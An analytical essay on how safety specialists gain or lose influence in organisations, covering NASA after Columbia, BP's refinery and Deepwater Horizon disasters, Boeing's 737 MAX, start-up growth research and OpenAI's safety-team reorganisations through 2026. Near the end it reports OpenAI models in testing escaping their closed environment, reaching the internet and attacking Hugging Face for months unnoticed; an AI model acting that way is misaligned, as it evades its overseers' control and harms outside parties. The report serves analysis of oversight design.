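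The warrants lasted about a year. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority from individual warrant holders to NASA's existing engineering departments. He kept the separation that the Board had wanted. Program managers could not change the technical requirements for safe operation, and the engineers who set them answered to the administrator through the heads of the space centres. Before a flight, the engineers certified that the requirements were good enough, the program manager certified that he had met them, and the safety staff certified that this was true. This arrangement kept authority closer to the people doing the technical work, but they may have found it harder to stay detached from a project they worked on every day.

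A dispute in the summer of 2006 tested the reforms. O'Connor, still NASA's head of safety, and chief engineer Christopher Scolese refused to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

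O'Connor deferred to the shuttle managers in 2003. Three years later he opposed them in a formal review, and the one person above both sides had to hear the argument and decide himself. This was a large improvement in how NASA handled a disagreement, but it is much weaker evidence of influence because the launch went ahead anyway.

The shuttles flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident, but this record doesn't show that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. At that rate, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing the next 22 without a loss.

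### BP before and after Texas City

In March 2005, workers starting up a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, blamed failings at every level of the company.

The refinery had belonged to Amoco, an American oil company that merged with BP in 1998. Amoco had a corporate group for process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous substances. The group reported to a senior vice president and issued standards for the refineries. After the merger, BP dismantled the group, spread its work among the business units and replaced part of it with voluntary committees. This saved money, but process-safety specialists no longer reported to the senior managers of the refining business.

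At the Chemical Safety Board's urgent request, BP set up an independent inquiry, known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt thanks BP for funding the panel and calls its work thorough and independent. The panel found that the specialists' input was scattered and too weak to affect BP's strategic decisions (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

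Senior managers, meanwhile, were relying on the wrong measure. The panel found, as Izundu reports, that BP took its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were also safe from explosions. Personal injuries mostly come from falls, cuts and similar accidents. They happen often enough for managers to get a new figure every month, and BP had reduced them. But precautions such as wearing gloves and holding the handrail do not stop a tower from overflowing. A manager with a good injury rate would have seen little reason to consult the process-safety specialists.

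The Baker Panel proposed a smaller transfer of authority than the Columbia Board did. The panel recommended better process-safety support for refinery managers, better audits and closer supervision by BP's board of directors, according to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*. Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions* adds that the panel wanted an outside monitor for five years and clearer accountability within the refining managers' own reporting line. The Chemical Safety Board asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety. These proposals left decisions with line managers but aimed to give those managers better information and closer oversight. BP also strengthened its headquarters function for safety and operations.

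### Deepwater Horizon and the central safety organization

On April 20, 2010, three years after the Baker Panel reported, gas burst from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, and the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 people. The explosion suggests that a stronger safety function at headquarters had not given specialists enough influence over drilling. It doesn't prove that the panel's recommendations failed, because the panel had examined only BP's American refineries.

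The crew had tested the well that day by lowering the pressure inside it, which should have stayed low if the cement at the bottom was holding. The pressure kept rising, but the people on the rig convinced themselves that the cause was harmless. A presidential commission later found that BP had no procedure requiring them to ask an expert on shore about a strange result. Managers from BP and the rig's owner were aboard at the time, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work, so BP was still rewarding the same measure that had misled it at Texas City.

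BP had also recently separated the reporting lines of its drilling engineers and its operations staff in the Gulf. Three days before the explosion, the manager responsible for the well emailed his superior that he no longer knew what he had the authority to decide. This resembles what Davis and Lawrence called anarchy in a matrix. Investigators did not find that the reorganization caused the explosion, but the email illustrates the risk that, in the months when a firm is changing its structure, people lose the old understanding of who decides before they form a new one.

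In September 2010 BP's incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a central safety and operational risk organization whose head would report to him. It placed its own specialists inside the operating businesses and gave them the right to intervene in technical work. A process-safety specialist could now work alongside a refinery's staff but report to someone outside the refinery.

BP's count of its most serious leaks and other process-safety events fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. Part of the fall must be because BP was selling large parts of its business, including the Texas City refinery, to pay for the oil spill. Any company would probably also have been more careful after such a disaster, however it was organized.

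### Boeing's engineers

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor was giving a false reading. Congressional investigators named production pressure, faulty design assumptions and a culture of concealment among the causes, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

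In the Boeing case, the closest thing to a safety unit is a group of employees known as authorized representatives. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, lets them check on its behalf that an aircraft meets its rules, but Boeing pays them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives. Of those who replied, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

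In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the new software activated by mistake in a simulator, and he judged the result potentially catastrophic. At least four of the representatives learned of this, but investigators found no sign that any of them told the FAA. NASA's safety staff had also stayed silent, rather than raising concerns and being overruled.

Democrats on the committee wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republicans called it partisan. That calls for caution about the report's general verdict on Boeing's culture, but it matters less for a survey result or a simulator record, which both sides could check.

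Boeing had changed its structure before the report came out. Its engineers had mostly answered to the managers of their aircraft programs and business units. In September 2019 the company announced that all of them would report to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. It also created a central product safety organization under the chief engineer and a safety committee on the board of directors.

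An expert panel convened by the FAA examined the results and published its findings in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. It found that Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with the authorized representatives, but that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and the order of furloughs. It also found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture very differently, and that many employees did not understand how to report a concern.

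The finding on pay concerns people whose job was to refuse unsafe work, which makes it among the best evidence for the prediction that whoever seems to control pay and promotion prevails under dual reporting. The new reporting line had not fully protected these people, because the managers they might offend still had some say over their pay.

A month before the panel published its report, the plug covering an unused door opening blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Factory workers had removed four bolts and never put them back. This was a failure of manufacturing and record-keeping, so it is weak evidence about whether design engineers should report to a chief engineer. A product can become unsafe at a stage the reorganized specialists do not cover.

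In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorized representative to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, although the representative had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Such pressure had therefore continued after four years of the new structure. Yet, unlike with the simulator test in 2012, the representative had made an independent judgement and the regulator found out about the pressure.

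The FAA has also become more confident in Boeing. It renewed the company's right to use its own representatives for three years from June 2025, and in late September it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new aircraft. In October it raised Boeing's 737 MAX production limit from 38 to 42 a month. These decisions came after nearly two years of close FAA supervision, and nobody can say how much of any improvement came from the reporting lines.

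### Hopkins's case for a separate line to the top

Andrew Hopkins, the sociologist who recommends a version of dual reporting, wrote books about both BP disasters. His argument begins with the incentives of a business unit's manager, who has to meet production and cost targets every month. Major accidents are so rare that she could neglect the risk for her whole career and never have one. If the specialists who understand the danger report to her, she weighs their warnings against her targets and decides which ones to pass on to her superiors.

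A warning may then have to pass through several managers in the same position. If each passes on 70% of the serious warnings he receives, only 24% get through four managers to the chief executive. Suppose specialists instead report through a chief engineer with no production targets, with only two people between them and the chief executive. Then 49% get through, even if those two are no better than the managers at passing on bad news. They probably would be better, since passing it on is their job.

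Hopkins is sceptical of trying to fix this by improving a company's culture. He thinks culture largely follows from structure, and that people will learn to take major hazards seriously if somebody powerful regularly asks about them and has no reason to prefer good news. NASA's experience supports him on this point. The agency put up posters telling staff to speak up if something wasn't safe, and Rocha quoted one of them in the email he did not send.

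But the cases also show that a reporting line to the top may have little effect. O'Connor had one in January 2003, and so did the corporate risk function at Anglo American, which failed to influence how the Grosvenor mine managed its hazards. BP's strengthened headquarters function did not prevent the mistakes on the Deepwater Horizon. Hopkins could fairly reply that none of these organizations followed his whole proposal, because their central specialists lacked either a strong presence in the business or real authority over it. But that means the reporting line is only one part of what makes the structure work.

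Balu's 2019 thesis also found that leadership support, management systems and a specialist's personal credibility matter as well as the reporting line. BP's missing procedure shows why management systems might matter. If the rig crew had been required to phone an engineer about a strange test result, doing so would not have taken unusual courage or good judgement. The finding about leadership support fits the contrast between Ham, who asked who wanted the pictures, and Griffin, who listened to a formal objection before rejecting it.

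Personal credibility can help or harm safety. During Columbia's flight, the managers relied on a respected expert on the shuttle's tiles, who assured them early on that the foam had caused only minor damage. He had done no analysis of this strike, and he was wrong. The engineers who doubted him had evidence but less standing, and the managers believed him because he was experienced, was easy to reach and agreed with them.

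### Knowing how it ended

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how a historical conflict ended think the outcome was more predictable than people who don't know do. Accident investigators have the same problem. Once they know that foam destroyed Columbia, the emails about foam stand out from thousands of messages about other worries that came to nothing. The Columbia Board invited a researcher to speak to it about this hindsight bias, but people who know about the bias are still prone to it.

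Some of the Board's criticisms depend less on hindsight than others. A good test is whether a criticism would still seem reasonable if Columbia had landed safely. It is fairer to fault managers for not asking for pictures of the wing than for not knowing it was broken, because they already knew that the strike was unusually large and that the engineers' model had not been built for it. Getting the pictures would have taken some time and interrupted a few experiments.

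The choice of cases is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know which structure works best. Suppose that 80 of 100 companies have safety specialists who report to line managers, and 20 have an independent safety unit. Suppose also that the structure makes no difference, so 5% of each group has a disaster. Investigators will study five disasters and find specialists under line managers in four of them. They may conclude that this structure is dangerous, when it is only more common.

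NASA completed 87 shuttle flights between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and its safety staff depended on the programs for money the whole time. An investigator who had studied any of those flights would probably have found the safety staff just as silent in the same meetings, even though the shuttle landed safely. The funding arrangement therefore cannot explain by itself why the accident happened on Columbia's final flight. It may still have been unsafe, since NASA may have been lucky on the earlier flights.

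The Columbia Board's choice of model organizations had the opposite problem, because the Board chose them for their good records. It did not look for organizations that had suffered disasters despite having independent technical authorities, or for safe ones whose specialists answered to line managers. The Navy's reactor program had avoided reactor accidents, but the Navy still lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s. It introduced its current submarine safety program after the first sank.

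The agreement between the inquiries is also less impressive than it looks. They may well have been right, but they did not all reach their conclusions independently, because some of the same people worked on them. In *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, published by the MIT Energy Initiative, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson says that she sat on the Baker Panel and advised both the Columbia Board and the presidential commission on the oil spill. Another member of the Baker Panel, Frank Bowman, had run the Navy's reactor program, which the Columbia Board greatly admired. A retired submarine admiral led the committee of Boeing's board that recommended the 2019 changes.

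A company could avoid much of this bias by investigating ordinary decisions before it has a disaster. It might pick ten past launches at random, give an outside team the emails and meeting notes, and conceal how each product turned out until the team had judged the decision. The company could then learn whether its safety specialists were also silent in the meetings before successful launches.

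## Studies of fast-growing technology companies

NASA, BP and Boeing were decades old when investigators examined their safety specialists. A young AI company can double in size within a year, and that growth can weaken its safety unit even if every manager supports the unit.

A safety unit can grow and still have less time for each launch if the number of launches grows faster. Suppose a company has ten safety reviewers and ten launches a quarter, so each launch gets 13 weeks of one reviewer's time. Two years later it has twenty reviewers and 120 launches a quarter, so each launch gets about two weeks, a sixth of what it got before. The company would need 120 reviewers to give each launch 13 weeks again.

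It could sort launches by risk instead. If only 15 of the 120 are dangerous, the reviewers can still spend 13 weeks on each of those and about three days on each of the others. But somebody has to identify the 15 in advance, and product teams have a reason to make their launches look low-risk.

Growth also multiplies the connections between units. Since n units form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a firm that grows from six units to twenty-four goes from 15 pairs to 276. The pairs that include the safety unit rise from 5 to 23, which a few liaison people could probably cover, but the pairs that exclude it rise from 10 to 253. Any of these might agree on something that affects safety. For example, a research team might lend a sales team an untested model for a demonstration.

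### How quickly units multiply

The sociologist Peter Blau proposed in 1970 that organizations divide into more parts as they grow, but at a slowing rate. He used the term differentiation for the number of separate parts, not for the differences in outlook that Lawrence and Lorsch measured. He based the theory on US employment security agencies, public bodies that handle unemployment benefits and job placement.

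Suppose the number of units doubles each time the workforce quadruples. A firm with 60 people in 6 units would have 24 units by the time it employed 960. The number of pairs of units would grow about 18-fold and the workforce 16-fold, so coordination work per employee would rise only slightly. But the average unit would have grown from 10 people to 40. A liaison who once knew everyone in a product unit would now know only a few of its members, and might miss a risky feature that the others were building.

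Blau also proposed that an organization with more parts needs more administrators to coordinate them. This agrees with Galbraith's view that a firm adds integrating devices as it needs them, but it doesn't show that the firm adds them in time. In nine years of data on 134 universities, Blau's theory explained differences between large and small organizations better than it explained changes within a single organization. A company therefore can't assume that it will gain safety liaisons automatically as it grows. *Blau's Theory of Differentiation* (1977) adds that his generalizations describe patterns without explaining them, and that the patterns hold because people follow certain practices. If so, managers who follow different practices could get a different structure.

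### What founders leave behind

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies studied how such practices begin. Its researchers approached 376 young technology firms in Silicon Valley, mostly in 1994 and 1995, and 173 took part. The typical firm was six years old. The researchers asked a founder of each firm what organizational model he or she had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. They classified the answers by why employees would stay, how the firm would control their work, and whom it would hire. Most founders' answers fitted one of five models, at least roughly:

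| Model | Why people stay | What controls their work | Whom the firm hires | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Colleagues and culture | People with the skills it needs now | 34% |
| Commitment | Attachment to the firm | Colleagues and culture | People who fit in | 13% |
| Star | Challenging work | Professional standards | People with great potential | 11% |
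| Autocracy | Money | The boss's direct oversight | People with the skills it needs now | 7% |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Formal procedures | People with the skills it needs now | 6% |

In *Building the iron cage* (1999), James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton examined how founding conditions affected the later growth of management and administration. The founder's model predicted how many managers and administrators a firm had years later, while the current chief executive's model did not. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996), an earlier paper on 100 of the firms, found that founders' models also shaped personnel management, including when a firm appointed its first full-time personnel manager. This supports Child's view that leaders choose their firm's structure, but suggests that they make much of that choice early. A chief executive who wants a stronger safety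 unit may have to work against habits that a predecessor started.

Changing those habits has a cost. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, used 327 yearly turnover figures from 101 of the firms. On average, 13% of a firm's employees left each year. The researchers counted on how many of the three dimensions the current chief executive's model differed from the founder's. In their simplest equation, the square root of the annual turnover rate is 2.594 + 0.660 × the number of dimensions changed, which gives these rates:

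| Dimensions changed | Square root of turnover | Employees leaving per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.594 | 7% |
| 1 | 3.254 | 11% |
| 2 | 3.914 | 15% |
| 3 | 4.574 | 21% |

The difference between the first and last rows is about 14 percentage points. Baron and colleagues give it as 3.92 points, but they squared only the increase and left out the constant. The coefficient hardly changed when they accounted for each firm's size, age, funding and other characteristics.

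Firms that replaced their chief executive also lost more employees, but most of that link disappeared once the researchers controlled for changes in the firms' way of working. A new chief executive who keeps the old way of working may therefore threaten a safety unit less than a founder who abandons it.

The people who left seem to have been mainly long-serving employees. With recent turnover held constant, each changed dimension was associated with a fall of 4.6 percentage points in the share of staff with at least five years at the firm. This matters to a safety specialist because a working relationship with an engineer lasts only while both of them stay. At the average turnover of 13%, 57% of employees would remain after four years, and both members would remain in about 33% of specialist-engineer pairs. At 26%, only 30% of employees and 9% of pairs would remain. These figures make the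 simplifying assumption that everyone is equally likely to leave.

A serious weakness of the study is that the researchers did not know when each firm's model had changed. High turnover might have led a firm to change its model, rather than the reverse. Baron and colleagues argue against this partly because many of the changes, such as a move to autocracy, would have been odd remedies for high turnover. Also, no interviewee described changing the model in response to turnover. Their argument is plausible, but they call their results suggestive rather than definitive.

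Later results from the project have a similar weakness, because a firm that is already failing has more reason to change its founder's model. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) reported that firms that made such a change were three times more likely to fail. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, argue that changing the model destabilizes a firm more than replacing its founder with an outside chief executive.

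*Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence of cause and effect because it uses employees' premature deaths, which a start-up's performance is unlikely to cause. After losing someone who had joined in its first year, a start-up had lower revenue and fewer employees for at least ten years. Losing a later joiner had only a small, temporary effect. The study did not examine safety staff separately, but its results make it more plausible that early employees have knowledge or connections that later recruits can't easily replace.

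### When to introduce formal safety reviews

About 42% of founders in medical technology and research chose the star model, compared with under 2% in other industries. This model relies on talented professionals to judge their own work. An AI company founded by researchers may well start with this model. If it later requires a formal safety review before each launch, it moves towards bureaucracy, at least for launch decisions.

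The 16 firms that moved to bureaucracy from the engineering model or from no clear model lost more staff than comparable firms that kept their original approach. Only one firm moved from the star model to bureaucracy, so its very high turnover is weak evidence. Firms that were bureaucratic from the start had no more turnover than others, but there were only three of them. The founder of one wrote the employee handbook in the first year and built systems suited to a far larger company. Baron and colleagues suggest that such firms may have hired people better prepared for a mature organization.

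By the same reasoning, an AI company would find it easier to introduce a launch review with 30 employees than with 3,000, because engineers who strongly disliked formal reviews could then decide not to join. But reviewing a few launches is a much smaller change than adopting a new employment model, so the table's turnover figures probably overstate how many employees would leave because of it.

### The first person in a post

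Beckman and Burton (2008), in *Founding the future*, found that firms that started with few specialist posts were less likely to develop a full set later, and that founding teams with narrow experience had trouble adding the expertise they lacked. A company without a safety specialist in its early years may therefore be slow to appoint one, even after its products become dangerous.

The first person to hold a post in a firm also affects how long their successors stay. Burton and Beckman showed this in 2007 with data from the Stanford project. They compared the first holder's professional background with what was normal for the post and looked at how soon successors left. If the first holder had an unusual background, all successors tended to leave sooner. Successors who shared the first holder's background stayed longer than those who did not, even when that background was unusual for the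 post. Those whose background was both normal for the post and similar to the first holder's stayed longest.

Suppose an engineer becomes a start-up's first head of finance. She builds her own forecasting software and leaves most of the accounting to an outside firm, and her colleagues come to expect any head of finance to work this way. An experienced accountant who takes over may disappoint them, despite being well qualified for the job elsewhere. Another engineer would meet their expectations more easily.

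The first person to hold a new head of safety post might leave a similar legacy, though this is an inference from other posts. Suppose she is a well-known machine learning researcher who influences launches by running her own experiments and talking to model developers as an equal. The company may never give her the right to delay a launch, because she doesn't need it. Her successor has spent twenty years in chemical plants and knows how to run a formal review, but he lacks her standing with the developers and the company has no review for him to run.

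The post of head of AI safety is also so new that no background is typical for it. Colleagues may therefore rely more on the first holder's example when they judge a successor. A company could reduce this reliance by writing down which decisions the post covers, what information its holder receives, and when the holder can delay a launch. It can also change the post between holders. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI planned to replace its departing head of safety with an executive in charge of both research and safety.

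Burton and Beckman measured how long people stayed in their jobs, which is a poor guide to influence because a head of safety who never objects to anything might keep her job for ten years. An unusual first appointment might also be a sign that the firm is disorganized, in which case successors would leave early regardless of the first holder's background.

### When start-ups need managers

A safety specialist in a firm without managers has nobody to appeal to when an engineer ignores her. *The myth of the flat start-up* (Lee, 2022) found that, in a large sample of game developers, those with fewer levels of management produced more novel games but did worse commercially. Lee argues that the few managers had too much to direct, while employees drifted into power struggles and aimless exploration. In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Why startups need hierarchical structure*, Lee said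 that successful flat firms usually start adding levels of management at about 20 or 30 employees.

The findings of another study seem to support the opposite advice. Lee and Kim (2024), in *When do startups scale?*, found that start-ups which advertised early for managers or salespeople were more likely to fail, and no more likely to reach a successful sale or stock market listing. The study used 6.3 million job postings from more than 38,000 American start-ups, according to Steimer (2024), in *Ready to scale your startup*.

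The two results are compatible because Lee and Kim treated these advertisements as a sign that a firm was committing itself to expansion, perhaps before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. A firm can expand too early and still have too few managers for its staff. Neither study counted safety specialists. Appointing one need not commit a firm to expansion, and a specialist who asks for more testing might even discourage a premature launch.

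### Growth at AI companies

AI companies such as Anthropic are now far larger than the firms in these studies. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). In the Stanford turnover data, the median firm had about 40 employees and the largest about 1,660. Advice to add managers at 20 or 30 employees comes too late for Anthropic, but it may help a start-up that builds on Anthropic's models.

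The research on specialist posts covers functions such as finance, personnel and sales, and none of these studies followed a safety post as a firm grew. A firm notices neglected payroll or sales much sooner than a neglected rare hazard, so growing firms may be slower to strengthen a safety post than the research on other specialists suggests.

Evidence on how fast growth affects employees is more general. Bort, Wiklund and Yu (2025), in *Firm Growth and the Job Satisfaction of the Startup Workforce*, analysed online reviews by 7,962 employees of 263 start-ups. Satisfaction was highest when a firm's workforce grew by about 138% a year, for example from 100 people to 238. In firms that grew faster, reviews pointed to less trust and more office politics. Bort and colleagues call the support for this pattern modest, and people who write online reviews may not be typical employees. Still, a safety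 specialist who relies on persuasion would probably find her job harder where colleagues trust each other less.

Anthropic may be near that rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky estimates its median employee has been there for about nine months. If hardly anyone had left, the company would have doubled in nine months, a growth rate of about 152% a year. Departures would make the true rate lower. If the estimate is right, a safety specialist who knew every colleague in January would have known fewer than half of the staff by November.

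Frequent reorganizations, which hampered the AI ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, may add to the problem. According to two Chinese summaries of an August 2026 Financial Times report, OpenAI had reorganized nearly five times that year (龙, *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*) or nearly six (凤凰网科技, *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI*, 2026).

The number of employees also understates how much work there is to check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A safety specialist who had to read that much for each of 40 colleagues would need about 800 hours a week.

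She could use agents to do some of the reading. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees already build tools to monitor their agents. A safety unit with good tools might keep up with a much larger company than the invented reviewers could. But if the tools flag 50 possible problems a day and she has time to investigate five, her influence will depend on which five she chooses.

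## OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. Between May 2024 and February 2026 it dissolved three safety teams, and in the summer of 2026 it put the remaining ones under a research executive. OpenAI has published its rule for when it should stop developing a dangerous model, and it first had to apply that rule in August 2026.

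### Three dissolved teams

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that the company had put products ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

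Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised 20% of compute. If that is right, it is better evidence of weak influence than the team's dissolution, because the team could not get OpenAI to keep a public promise even when the chief scientist led it.

Miles Brundage led a second team, AGI Readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes the team's task as thinking about policies to help both the company and society. When Brundage resigned in October 2024, OpenAI moved the team's economists under its chief economist and spread the other members among existing teams. Some projects went to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI dissolved that team in February 2026, after 16 months.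 It gave Achiam the title of chief futurist, and he left in July.

Brundage's account is useful because it doesn't fit either side's story very well. He wrote that no leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. But he also told colleagues that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising a concern. He had some reason to be kind, since he was leaving on good terms and OpenAI had offered him support, but nobody obliged him to make that remark.

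Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, was far more critical. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August. At the 13% average annual turnover in the Stanford study of start-ups, OpenAI would have lost about four of the 30 instead of 14. Kokotajlo thought that people were "individually giving up", though he could not speak for all of them. His count excludes staff who work on the safety of current models. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record but gave no other number.

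Some OpenAI staff may have been unhappy before 2024 without saying so publicly. Until May of that year, the company required departing employees to sign lifetime agreements not to criticize it if they wanted to keep their vested shares. The sudden run of complaints in 2024 could therefore reflect greater freedom to speak as well as a change in the company.

### Preparedness and the new reporting lines

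Another team, Preparedness, worked closer to launch decisions. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, made the team responsible for testing for and forecasting severe risks and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee that advises the company's leadership. In late 2025 the company sought a technical lead for this work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

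That same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to offer AI erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO, OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, and she called the allegation false. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. But if her colleagues believed she was fired for opposing a launch, some of them probably became more cautious about raising objections, whatever the real reason.

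In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had run OpenAI's safety systems for two years, left during a restructuring. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

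The memo, which Wired obtained, is good evidence of the new reporting lines, because employees would have noticed if Chen had misstated who they reported to. It is weaker evidence of the motive, because Chen is unlikely to have told several thousand people that the company wanted fewer delays, even if that was the reason.

The next change is disputed. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Its work had passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Scandinaro stayed at the company to study AI systems that improve themselves. On August 18 a spokesperson denied that OpenAI had disbanded the team, in a statement added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that the research leaders for each kind of risk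 all reported to Jain, whom the statement called head of safety. Together with the July memo, this gives the following reporting chain:

```
Cybersecurity lead            →
Biological and chemical lead  →   Saachi Jain  →  Mia Glaese
AI self-improvement lead      →
```

The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. TNW points out that nobody disputes that the work was divided among senior staff, so the disagreement may be mostly about whether several leads with a common boss still count as a team. It matters more whether the leads have their own testers and whether the managers of the existing teams also direct their work, but neither is public.

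OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness as separate people who may each propose changes to the company's risk rules. If nobody has replaced Scandinaro, one fewer safety specialist now has that right. The loss would be small, because the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and several others also have it.

### Earlier influence or more independence

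Chen justified the July change by saying that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar reason for the later changes, saying they would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

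The Hugging Face incident is probably the best argument for this position. During testing, OpenAI models escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's freely available AI software. TNW reports that this went on for months before anyone noticed. A safety unit that examined models only before launch would not have been monitoring these tests. Specialists who work beside the researchers might learn of a risky test before it starts, and a shared boss can order a change without a long negotiation.

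A shared boss can also give safety work better access to scarce resources. When OpenAI moved its research into more secure environments in August, it moved safety and alignment work first. A separate safety unit might have had to argue for that priority.

Critics reply that safety staff under a research executive have less independence and less power to delay a product. Suppose the cybersecurity lead wants three more weeks of tests and the model's developers want to continue. Because Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, she can settle the matter herself, and the chief executive may never hear about the objection.

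Dividing the work by subject creates another difficulty, because the risks affect each other. According to OpenAI's framework, a model able to break out of its test environment could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk, so someone has to read the cyber results together with the others. Jain can do this according to OpenAI, but it is less clear from the Financial Times's account who does.

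The company's argument seems right for designing and training a model, when changes are still easy to make, and the critics' seems right for the last weeks before a launch, when someone may have to refuse. OpenAI could get most of the benefits of both approaches by keeping specialists inside research and leaving the launch decision to people outside it. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company, might fill that outside role, but the company's leadership appoints its chair and appoints its members for one-year terms.

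### What a dissolved team can tell an outsider

These changes may not all be losses of influence. Dissolving a safety team is weaker evidence of lost influence if the company often dissolves teams for other reasons.

A safety team's disappearance is weaker evidence that it had lost influence if the company reorganizes constantly. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the team is equally likely to have kept or lost its influence. In a stable company, 50% of teams that lose influence might disappear within a year, compared with 5% of those that keep it. If the team disappears within that year, the observer should be 91% sure that it had lost influence. In a company that reorganizes constantly, the figures might be 75% and 60%, and the observer should be only 56% sure. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI is clearly closer to the second company.

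A firm can also dissolve a safety team for an ordinary reason. Superalignment and AGI Readiness both ended when their leaders left, and OpenAI may have had nobody suitable to run them. That does not make the loss harmless, since leaders may leave because nobody listens to them.

A merger is equally weak evidence that influence has grown. OpenAI gave Glaese a title with "safety" in it and described the change as closer integration, but a company can announce new titles and reporting lines without giving safety staff more influence. Years after Boeing's engineers got a new reporting line, managers could still pressure the employees who checked aircraft.

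Money and computing power for safety can also grow while safety teams lose influence. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models took extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored use itself took. If that use took 40 of every 100 units of the company's computing power, monitoring would take another 8. The 20% promised to Superalignment was meant for researchers who chose their own projects, whereas this computing power goes to an automated safeguard. Still, it is a large amount, and OpenAI accepted it in the same summer that it rearranged the Preparedness team.

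### How the August slowdown happened

OpenAI's safety decisions that summer concerned a model called Astra as well as the Hugging Face incident. Its own posts give this order of events:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Stopped research work in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, and paused some training for two weeks |
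| August 6 | Concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra |
| August 7 | Announced a pause in internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| August 18 | Reported that many Astra tasks were still on hold, as was its largest planned training run |
| August 28 | Restarted the large training run |
| September 1 | Announced that Astra had reached the critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
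| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

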